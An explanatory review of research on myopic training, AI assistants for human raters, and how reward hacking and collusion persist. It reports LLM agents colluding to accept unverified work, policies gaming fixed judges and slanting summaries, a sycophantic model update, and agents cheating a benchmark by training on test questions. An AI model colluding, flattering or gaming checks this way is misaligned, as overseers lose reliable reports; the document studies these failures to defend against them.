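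In 93.6% of games across ten models, both agents eventually accepted work without the log. Claude Opus 4.6, the best worker of the ten models, colluded in 82% of rounds on the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison. Nobody updated any weights during these games, so the agents changed in context, through their memory of earlier rounds and the private notes they wrote after each one. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Some pairs made an explicit agreement, but in others one agent relaxed the rule privately and the other did the same.

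This result is a concern for anyone who grades an assistant by whether the work it approved turned out well. When the policy is usually right, the assistant can score well by approving everything, so it has little incentive to look for the occasional fault or exploit.

A penalty for approving bad work could restore the incentive to check, but it would have to be large. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting faulty work. Without the log, rejecting pays better only if

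$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.87$, the penalty must exceed about 11. If the policy improved until it was right 95% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 36. A fixed penalty that worked early in training could stop working as the policy got better.

PROVE rewards evidence instead. If the complete log arrived, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. If it didn't, rejecting the work earns 0 and accepting it earns −1, even when the work later proves correct. A program checks whether the log arrived, so the agents can't earn reward by persuading each other. Luo and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-round games, in which the agents still saw the old scores and feedback.

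In ten-round games on new tasks, collusion fell from 65.0% of rounds to 1.0%. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before (86.5% correct, compared with 87.0%). In games where the complete log could get through, they accepted 92.3% of the work whose log arrived, almost the same as the untrained model, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. A trained agent also kept to the rule when its partner was untrained. It accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

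Both agents used the same weights, so PROVE trained workers and checkers jointly. It reduced collusion because neither agent could earn training reward by accepting unseen work. Luo and colleagues also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. After four updates, task success was 80.8% without this reward and 86.7% with it, and collusion was higher without it. As in V1, a reward aimed at one role affected the other through the shared weights.

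In the one round of collusion that remained after training, an agent had written that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". A capable model can come up with the bargain by itself, although collusion doesn't require intent.

Neither study included a human rater or a policy under myopic training. PROVE isn't fully myopic, because it rewards a private note according to the agent's verdict in the next round. This is a sensible way to teach agents to write better notes, but myopic training would remove that later reward, and Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the method would work without it. PROVE also requires a rule for which a program can check the evidence, for example by looking for a missing log. A check like that can't settle whether a summary has a misleading tone, which is a matter of judgment.

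Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same kind of game to find out what keeps collusion going once it has started. After the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, pairs on three different models still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. Replacing one agent also ended the pair's collusion while there was no reward, but the remaining agent, unlike the pricing agents, still accepted unverified work from its new partner in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

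In the simplest intervention, which was also the most useful for a rater's assistant, Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work for the colluding agents to check. The colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory of the earlier rounds never did.

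## Does freezing the assistant stop the leakage?

Freezing the assistant doesn't stop leakage, because its fixed weights still contain whatever it learned about later results. Freezing does keep the assistant from learning about hacks that only the newly trained policy could finish. But a policy that trains for a long time against a fixed assistant learns to exploit the assistant's mistakes. If developers respond by retraining the assistant on the policy's latest results, they bring back the long-term incentive.

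### A frozen model in the loan task

The most direct evidence comes from a variant of the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues gave each of the policy's summaries to a language model with fixed weights, which accepted or rejected the applicant, and they used the score of that decision as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, so the policy's own later decisions had no effect on the reward for its summaries. But the policy quickly learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions varied with the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed.

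Freezing the assistant rules out the explanation that it and the policy developed a private code while both were learning. But the frozen assistant already reacted to tone, so the policy only had to learn which wording led to decisions that matched the biased labels. Freezing probably makes this easier, since wording that works early in training keeps working.

The frozen model stood in for the policy's future self rather than advising a human. It took part in the task, and the approval depended on its decisions. A frozen adviser makes no loan decisions, so the policy can influence only the advice the rater receives. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted policy will learn to steer a fixed model when steering raises the policy's immediate reward, but not how often such steering would get past a person.

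Farquhar and colleagues' comparison of the policy with a frozen reader during ordinary training gives some idea of what freezing prevents. If $R_{\text{policy}}$ is the reward for the policy's own decisions and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ the reward for the frozen model's decisions on the same summaries, the policy's "learned decision advantage" is

$$\frac{R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{policy}}}$$

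The advantage was low early in training and rose gradually to about 50% as the policy got better at reading its own hints. Freezing the assistant blocks that later improvement. But the myopic policy also had an advantage of about 50% with neutral summaries, simply from learning to make better loan decisions, so the first figure is not a clean measure of the improvement in reading hints.

### A hack that the old model rarely finishes

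An invented example shows more precisely what freezing limits. Suppose a reward hack takes three steps. Finishing it scores 1.0, abandoning it partway scores 0.3, and working honestly from the start scores 0.6. Developers train an assistant on an older model's records to forecast scores. Once that older model starts the hack, it continues with probability 0.1 at each of the two remaining steps. The developers then freeze the assistant, and the rater uses its forecasts as approval.

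The older model finishes only 1% of the hacks it starts, so the forecast for starting one is

$$0.1^2 \times 1.0 + (1 - 0.1^2) \times 0.3 = 0.307$$

This is well below 0.6, and the policy learns to work honestly at the first step. But the forecasts also cover situations in which the hack is already under way:

| Choice | Forecast by the frozen assistant | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
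| First step: work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First step: start the hack | 0.307 | 1.0 |
| Second step: abandon the hack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second step: continue the hack | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Third step: abandon the hack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third step: finish the hack | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the second and third steps, continuing the hack always has the higher forecast. A policy trained on these steps will learn to finish any hack already under way, although it never starts one on purpose. It might still end up partway through a hack after making a random choice or taking over another model's unfinished work.

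If the developers retrain the assistant on this policy's results, and those results include some tasks in which the hack had begun, the assistant learns that the policy always finishes the hack. Its forecast for starting then rises to 1.0, and the next round of myopic training teaches the policy to start. Without such tasks, the data would give no basis for changing the forecast, but training usually produces them because the policy tries random variations. Even if those variations made the policy abandon the hack 5% of the time at each step, starting would still be worth 0.93.

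This may happen even if the rater gives the forecasts only part of the weight. Suppose the rater, unaided, scores honest work 0.2 higher than the first step of the hack. The original assistant's forecasts also favor honest work, so the policy stays honest however much weight they get. The retrained assistant's forecasts favor the hack by 0.4, so the policy learns to start the hack once their weight exceeds $0.2/(0.2+0.4)$, or one third.

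The protection also depends on how the older model behaved. If it continues a hack with probability $q$ at each step, starting is worth

$$0.3 + 0.7q^2$$

This exceeds 0.6 when $q$ is above about 0.65, meaning the older model finishes at least 43% of the hacks it starts. The frozen assistant then favors the hack from the beginning. Developers could easily cause this by training the assistant on records from a model that had learned from final scores. Similarly, in the loan task, an unmodified language model will often finish the hack in response to a gloomy summary.

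### Retraining as policy iteration

Alternating between retraining the assistant and retraining the policy is a standard algorithm called policy iteration. The assistant estimates how well the current policy, $\pi_k$, will do after each possible step. The next policy then takes the step with the highest estimate in every situation:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

In each cycle, the assistant only describes what the current policy achieves, and the policy only compares immediate scores. Each step looks harmless alone, but in a finite task with accurate forecasts, repeating the cycle eventually produces a policy that is optimal for the measured score over the whole task. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to find the same policy, including any hacks that raise the score.

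Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic policy does at least as well as the expert behind its approval. Their theorem covers one round of this cycle. If a frozen assistant has learned from an older model's results, that model plays the expert's role, so freezing the assistant allows only one round of improvement over it. Retraining the assistant on the improved policy's results makes that policy the new expert.

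One retraining is enough in the three-step example because the forecasts are exact. Real forecasts miss small differences, so the policy learns a long hack gradually, starting from the last steps. Suppose the hack takes six steps, the older model again continues with probability 0.1 at each, and the assistant can't detect differences smaller than 0.01. Continuing is worth 0.7 more than abandoning at the last step, 0.07 more at the step before, and only 0.007 more at the step before that. The frozen assistant therefore teaches the policy only the last two steps. One retraining teaches the two steps before them, a second teaches the second step, and a third teaches the policy to start the hack. Developers who watched only how often the policy started hacks would see no change until after the third retraining.

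### Policies learn to exploit a fixed judge

Never retraining the assistant avoids this cycle, but it gives the policy a fixed target. The experiments on fixed targets replace the rater with an automated judge, so they show what a policy could learn if a person adopted a frozen assistant's opinions without checking them. Many of these experiments also train the policy short-sightedly, because it writes one answer and immediately receives one score.

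In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write replies for a mental health counselor. A fixed model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the replies. The scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the Qwen model's results on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a similar run on fiction, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

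A human rater would soon notice those habits, and could discount an assistant that kept praising them. The subtler errors of a fixed judge are more of a concern. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A fixed judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. To measure exploitation, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit, and calculated the weighted share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B:

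| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| New credit that was wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that was wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Separate medical benchmark | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

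The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the kinds of error were similar. For example, both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. A better frozen assistant should therefore slow exploitation considerably but not stop it.

Even an accurate judge can't make up for bad criteria, and an assistant that correctly forecasts a flawed score has the same problem. When the panel of three models compared answers using the criteria, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate.

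It would be useful to know before training which frozen assistants are dangerous. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose true score they could calculate exactly. The model being trained had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features that determined the decision. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing nearly every feature got full marks. The model trained with that checker came to cite around eight of the ten features late in training. In one run, its checker score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

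Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each checker on pairs of explanations written to include known faults, such as padding. This flawed checker preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and tended to score explanations too high. For a given rate of ranking errors, checkers that also scored too high did the most damage. But the amount of damage varied a lot between implementations. Compared with exact training, the flawed checker lowered the true score by 0.218 in the first implementation and by 0.017 to 0.096 in the second. The test is therefore better at identifying a risky checker than at predicting how much harm it will do.

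It also works only for faults that somebody has thought of. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, then used them to train policies. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring and others did not, but on ordinary answers both kinds agreed with the larger model to a fairly similar degree. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges scored worse and worse with the larger model as training went on. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with it, but by writing misleading answers that both the judges and the larger model overrated. One of these policies, based on a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

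So a fixed judge can look accurate on existing work and still give high scores to work that only a model trained against that judge would produce. Heath's approval classifiers also stayed fixed, but his runs were too short to test for this.

Myopic training limits some of the damage from a judge's errors. Ordinary training on step scores adds up the scores of later steps, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that this amplifies errors and lets a policy exploit steps whose scores are mistakenly high. Myopic training doesn't reward a policy for preparing for a later step that the judge overrates, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors about the current step.

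### How a frozen assistant goes out of date

A frozen assistant can also become outdated as the world changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this by removing one access rule from the checker's knowledge. Leaving out the most important rule changed 10% of all decisions, but the checker chose the worse explanation only about 4% of the time. Policies trained on a checker with a missing rule ended with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as those from exact training. Training compares answers with one another, so a checker that misjudges the level of every score may do no harm if it still ranks the answers correctly.

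Changes in the policy, however, can make its judge less reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, describes how training moves the policy's output away from the examples its judge was trained on, so the judge may rank that output incorrectly. V1 showed a related problem, since its judge was worse at choosing among the model's own programs when trained only on programs by the original version.

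Forecasts become outdated even for familiar steps, because their accuracy depends on what the policy will do next. In the three-step example, the frozen assistant values the start of the hack at 0.307, when the new policy would in fact score 1.0. Judged by the measured score, its ranking of the options is wrong, and this mistake protects the designers. But it would make the same mistake about a good plan. If the three steps were an unusual but legitimate experiment that the older model rarely completed, the assistant would still forecast 0.307, and the policy would never learn to begin the experiment, even once it could finish it. A rater who understood the plan could overrule the forecast, but raters most want an assistant's help with plans they can't assess alone.

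### When and how to retrain

A frozen assistant therefore holds back good plans along with hacks, while retraining it on results encourages both. Developers can retrain the assistant on fresh judgments of the policy's recent steps, which teaches it how to assess unfamiliar work, or on the policy's final results, which teaches it where each step now leads. Only retraining on final results drives policy iteration toward the measured score.

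The second kind of data is tempting because it is cheap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a method called PRIME, which continually retrains a step-level judge on whether the policy's final answers were correct. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit an outdated judge and avoids the expense of labeling steps. But if a rater relied on such a judge to give approval, each update would pass on more information about how the policy's latest strategies turn out.

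Retraining the judge on fresh preferences reduces exploitation but doesn't end it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly retrained a judge on preferences between the current policy's answers, with a larger model standing in for human raters. Over four rounds, the policies exploited the judge less and scored higher with the larger model, with most of the gain in the first three rounds. Some exploitation remained in every setup. Pooling the preferences from every round worked much better than keeping only the latest.

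Baldo and colleagues retrained their counseling judge once, with less success. They added about 15,000 examples of exploits to its original 30,000 training comparisons. The judge's accuracy on a test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy exploited it again, mostly in new ways. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching, and point out that it works only if someone can tell that the policy's behavior is bad. For example, a rater who sees nothing wrong with a cautious loan summary won't label it as an exploit.

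Developers can retrain a frozen assistant when it starts to fail instead of on a schedule. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this rule to an "Auditor" model that tries to detect exploits found by a "Hacker" model. After a warm-up period, the Auditor stays frozen until its average confidence in the Hacker's recent outputs rises above a threshold, which indicates that it is missing exploits. Its training data include earlier exploits, especially those it missed, so that it doesn't forget them. The rule is easy to apply there because the Hacker is meant to find exploits, but for an ordinary policy, high confidence could equally mean that the work has improved.

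Another option is to leave the judge frozen and correct its errors separately. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a second language model reads a sample of the policy's answers every five steps, looks for bad habits that the judge seems to reward, and writes a penalty for each new one. With these penalties, the final score on the counseling benchmark was 3.80 instead of 3.37. The method can only catch habits visible in the sampled answers, so it could easily miss a slanted loan summary.

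Developers could also stop training before exploitation outweighs improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy absorbs the criteria. With the weak judge, these probabilities stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores were still rising. Stopping then could limit exploitation of a frozen assistant's mistakes, but it probably wouldn't limit leakage from its correct forecasts, because the measured score would really be improving.

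Restarting the policy between rounds would not stop the leakage unless developers also restored the older assistant. Wolf and colleagues found that going back to the original model each time reliably avoided carrying over bad habits, although it limited how far the policy could improve. But the retrained assistant in the three-step example would still forecast 1.0 for starting the hack. That forecast is wrong for a restarted policy, which at first abandons most hacks, but myopic training would reward the policy for starting the hack and for each later step until the forecast came true. Even if no assistant were retrained, final outcomes could influence training again if developers chose among several frozen assistants by the final scores of the policies trained with them.

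A more promising rule is to update forecasters on the policy's new first steps but always have the same older model finish the task. The score for starting the three-step hack then stays at 0.307 however often developers retrain the assistant, because the older model still rarely finishes the hack. The drawback is that good plans beyond the older model's ability remain undervalued. The rule would not have helped in the loan task, where the frozen model completed the hack just by reacting to tone. Before relying on the rule, developers could deliberately start some known hacks and measure how often the older model finishes them.

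## Can the surrounding training process bring the long-term incentive back?

The surrounding training process can bring the long-term incentive back, at least in small simulations. Even if developers train the policy and the assistant myopically, they usually try several versions of each and keep the best. This selection acts as a second, slower optimizer, which can favor behavior that improves later results even though no single training step rewards it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very simple learners. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with language models, and applying the result to a rater's assistant is an inference.

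### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues begin with a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts better, or because its recommendations drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the loss of those users an "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. Such shifts can be welcome. A collision alarm, for example, prevents some of the crashes it warns about.

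Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behavior *present* if the behavior would raise measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may be too weak or have too little data to pursue an incentive revealed to it, so the absence of a behavior doesn't show that the incentive is hidden. They therefore built tests so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

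In these terms, myopic training hides the incentive for a multi-step reward hack but doesn't remove it. On the loan task, slanted summaries would still raise the final score. The incentive stays hidden only as long as no part of the whole training process favors policies because they raise that score.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the main test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

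| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A properly myopic learner should therefore defect, so in this test defection counts as a pass and cooperation as a failure.

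The learner had one parameter, which set its probability of defecting, and it couldn't observe its previous choice. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave future rewards no weight. Learners trained this way almost never failed.

The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. Every $T$ steps (the interval), the algorithm compares their performance. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training stayed fully myopic and the rewards did not change, but large populations often learned to cooperate.

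Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner by chance. It was also more common with short intervals, which give the algorithm more opportunities to copy such a learner.

The same thing happened in a test that involved only predictions. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero on the next step. Such a prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but made the next step easier. Ordinary training didn't lead learners to make this trade, but adding population-based training often did.

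### Why judging only the latest step was not enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training compared learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval, so it never added up rewards over time. Some populations still cooperated, even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because the current reward partly reflects earlier behavior. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating just before, and its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

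They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and receive 0. One switches to defecting. Because its previous choice was to cooperate, it receives 0.5, and the algorithm copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the copy also receives 0.5, since the learner it replaced had just cooperated. But the original defector receives −0.5, the lowest reward of the five, because its previous choice was to defect. If we follow the example one step further, both defectors receive −0.5 while the three cooperators still receive 0, and the algorithm starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

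Krueger and colleagues ran two more experiments to separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of this correlation. In one, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the first learner's parameters to raise its total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. So a longer horizon in the outer process is enough by itself to produce cooperation, even without copying the best performers.

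The other experiment had no outer process. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With no weight on the future, each estimate is the average reward received immediately after that action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that defects for a long stretch mostly receives −0.5, while one that cooperates for a long stretch mostly receives 0. The averages therefore reflect the learner's previous choices as well as its current action.

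In 3 of 5 runs, the Q-learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In a set of 30 runs that included these five, 10 failed the test, with both averages near −0.07. Some failures persisted for 50,000 steps. But the researchers had started the learner artificially, with one invented memory of a badly rewarded defection and its previous choice set to "cooperate". Without this start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

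Judging a rater's assistant only by short-term success may not be enough to keep the long-term incentive out. Suppose several assistants have each advised their own policy for a month, and developers compare them by today's ratings. Those ratings depend partly on how each assistant's earlier advice shaped its policy. An assistant that had steered its policy toward work that easily earns praise would score higher, even though the developers looked only at the latest step.

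### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran one copy of the environment for each learner and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. When a learner cooperated, the benefit went to the next learner in that copy. Cooperating no longer raised a learner's score relative to the others, so it didn't make population-based training more likely to copy that learner. For this to work, the copies must not influence one another. There should also be more learners than steps between score comparisons, or a learner can return to an environment it has improved before the algorithm compares the scores.

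In both tests, context swapping reduced far-sighted behavior to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped all the Q-learners from settling into cooperation.

It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks. They ran 20 matched trials with and without copying the most accurate networks over the least accurate every ten steps.

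Copying made the recommenders more accurate and helped them learn faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Greater accuracy didn't fully explain these changes. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with copying changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but below 60% they changed their users less.

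The simulation had these shifts built in, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real service. The results also depended on certain settings, such as the mix of users changing faster than their interests. But the experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can increase unrequested changes in users.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce those changes, and its main effect without copying was to slow learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the groups of users become less alike, so a recommender that has learned to serve one group may then be wrong for the next.

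Swapping assistants between policies would probably have the same problem. Developers could train ten policies and rotate ten assistants among them, so that no assistant gets all the credit for a policy it shaped. But the policies would diverge during training, and advice that suited one might not suit another. On the loan task, developers would also have to swap assistants between the summary and the decision. If the same assistant stayed for both steps, its score would still include the benefit of a slanted summary.

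### Selecting an assistant by its policy's score

Suppose developers train several critics for the loan task and reward each criticism only for how useful a person finds it at the time. None of the critics learns from loan decisions. But because of random differences in training, one critic points out thin margins slightly more often when the applicant is English. Its criticisms are all true, so the raters don't object.

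The developers then use each critic to help raters train a myopic policy. Like the critic rewarded for matching the labels, the uneven critic leads its policy to slant the summaries, and that policy gets the highest final score. The developers keep the uneven critic and use variations of it in the next round, again keeping whichever one leads to the highest score.

After enough rounds, the favored critic could be strongly biased even though nobody ever rewarded a critic or a summary for the final decision. If $m$ stands for a version of the assistant, the developers are searching for

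$$m^* = \arg\max_m \mathbb{E}\left[\text{final score} \mid \text{policy trained with advice from } m\right]$$

This differs from retraining an assistant on new outcomes, because here outcomes determine only which version is kept. This whole argument is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, since their outer process selected the learners themselves, not advisers to a human rater.

The number of versions matters, as population size did in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one critic in ten happens to have the useful bias. If developers try $n$ critics, the chance that at least one has it is

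$$1 - 0.9^n$$

That is 27% for three critics, 65% for ten and more than 99% for fifty. A small bias could be enough to get a critic selected. If it raised the share of matching decisions from 70% to 75%, the policy's average score would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. With 1,000 test applications for each policy, that increase is about two and a half times its standard error, so the developers would usually notice the difference and think they had found a better critic.

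Earlier work on choosing reward functions supports part of this inference. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes experiments in which a simulated bird searched three corridors for worms but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The worm could be up to eight steps away. For each planning limit, the researchers tried many reward functions that combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently, and kept the one that led to the most worms eaten over 10,000 steps. With the selected reward, the bird sometimes did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead and was rewarded only for eating. So choosing rewards by long-run results can make up for an agent's short-sightedness.

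In theory, the surrounding training process can fully make up for the lost long-term incentive. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) considers a planner whose only limitation is a short horizon. Its result implies that some reward function makes such a planner behave as well as one with unlimited foresight. That reward function contains the same information as a perfect expert's approval. A designer who searched widely enough among reward functions, comparing them only by final results, could find it without training a forecaster.

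Real developers search far less widely. They compare a handful of assistants and can't select a hack that none of them encourages. Evolutionary selection also generally needs more data than ordinary gradient-based training, as Farquhar and colleagues note. This suggests that choosing once among five assistants is much less risky than training an assistant directly on final scores. Repeated rounds of copying and variation are more dangerous, because small biases can accumulate.

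### How much selection by results already happens

Farquhar and colleagues say they chose the settings in their MONA experiments so that both kinds of training worked, without tuning them to a specific quantity. Their good results therefore involved little selection of this sort. A company trying to get the most from a myopic policy would probably tune it much harder.

Choosing among checkpoints doesn't always add a long-term incentive. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint after every training update and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of questions. The judge that supplied the training reward also scores the checkpoints, and the questions are the same for each one. A checkpoint can't score higher because the model changed the questions earlier in training, so the selection adds little beyond what training already rewarded.

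Developers of AI judges, however, compare them by the policies they produce. *RewardBench 2* (2025) argues that a good test of reward models, the models that score answers during training, should predict how well they work in use, including in training a policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with different judges and found that a judge's accuracy at picking the better answer was only weakly related to its policy's performance. On one dataset the correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.95 for a score that also took account of the judge's reasoning. The second score is useful if the policy's performance measures what people want. But a developer who adopts it because it predicts performance is also selecting judges by the performance of their policies, even without training a policy to compare them.

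Language-model developers now use population-based training too. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training several models in parallel, copying those that do best on a validation set, varying the copies' settings and stopping the worst runs. On reasoning and tool-use tasks, this produced stronger agents than independent training runs with the same total computing power. The researchers compared performance and did not test whether selection had revealed a hidden incentive.

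AI agents can also run the search themselves. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyzes 1,338 attempts by agents to improve a language model. The average attempt included about 4 training runs and 14 evaluations, which gives an agent many chances to keep whatever raised the score. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of the same ability, agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting an existing model someone else had already tuned.

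People's reactions can also be the measured result. In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it had released a GPT-4o update that was too eager to agree with users. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The update's training probably caused the flattery, since it gave weight to users' ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The comparison between versions then failed to screen it out. This was a single-step problem, but choosing an assistant for its users' satisfaction could let a long-term problem through in the same way.

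Later research has extended the general argument without repeating the experiment. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that reward hacking can arise from selecting among a model's outputs or revising its prompts, as well as from updating its weights. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that reproduced according to their scores on an alignment test. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a group that scored well but did harm, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The "models" were only collections of numbers, and Eicher didn't test whether selection made short-sighted learners plan ahead.

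*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by the original test's creators, comes closest to a language-model version of that test. One option is to describe the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but then cooperation might depend on the wording, or the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training data. The other is to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. Cooperation would then be more worrying, although a capable model might recognize the game from the published paper and hide how it would normally behave. The post reports no results, and it is mainly concerned with whether a model's initial training has already made it far-sighted, rather than whether developers make it so by choosing among versions.

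## Can the assistant be kept short-sighted too?

Developers can keep the assistant short-sighted by rewarding its advice only for how good a person judges it to be at the time. Then neither the policy nor the assistant trains on how tasks turned out, which removes the most direct way for long-term incentives to reach the policy. Several designs do this wholly or partly. But raters also learn from experience, so they can still pass on some long-term incentives. The policy may also miss good plans that nobody can yet explain.

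### Consulting copies of the policy

In the 2010s Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, described an agent called Arthur that takes whatever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Arthur corresponds to the policy and Hugh to the rater. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* lists powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time and hindsight as things that might help Hugh judge well. The first three only let Hugh think harder, but hindsight conflicts with keeping outcomes out of the ratings, because a rater who has seen what an action led to can reward it for that.

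Christiano's main idea was that Arthur could be the assistant too. When Hugh rates an action, he can put questions to another copy of Arthur. Hugh also rates that copy's answers, and can consult a further copy while doing so. This sounds circular, but developers can run it in rounds. In the first round, the rater works alone and myopic training produces a model $M_1$. In the next, the rater consults copies of $M_1$, and training on those ratings produces $M_2$. In general,

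$$M_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a A(s,a \mid M_k)$$

where $A(s,a \mid M_k)$ is the approval that the rater gives to action $a$ in situation $s$ after consulting $M_k$. The action can be a step in the task or an answer to one of the rater's questions.

On the loan task, a rater in a hurry might check only that a summary gives income and expenses, so $M_1$ learns to include both. In the next round, the rater asks a copy of $M_1$ what share of the teacher's income goes on expenses. The answer is 99%, so the rater marks down the summary that called her debt-to-income ratio very low, and $M_2$ learns to match its wording to the figures. The rater can then have copies of $M_2$ read the other applications, and catch the summary that stressed a missing credit history even though none of the applications included one.

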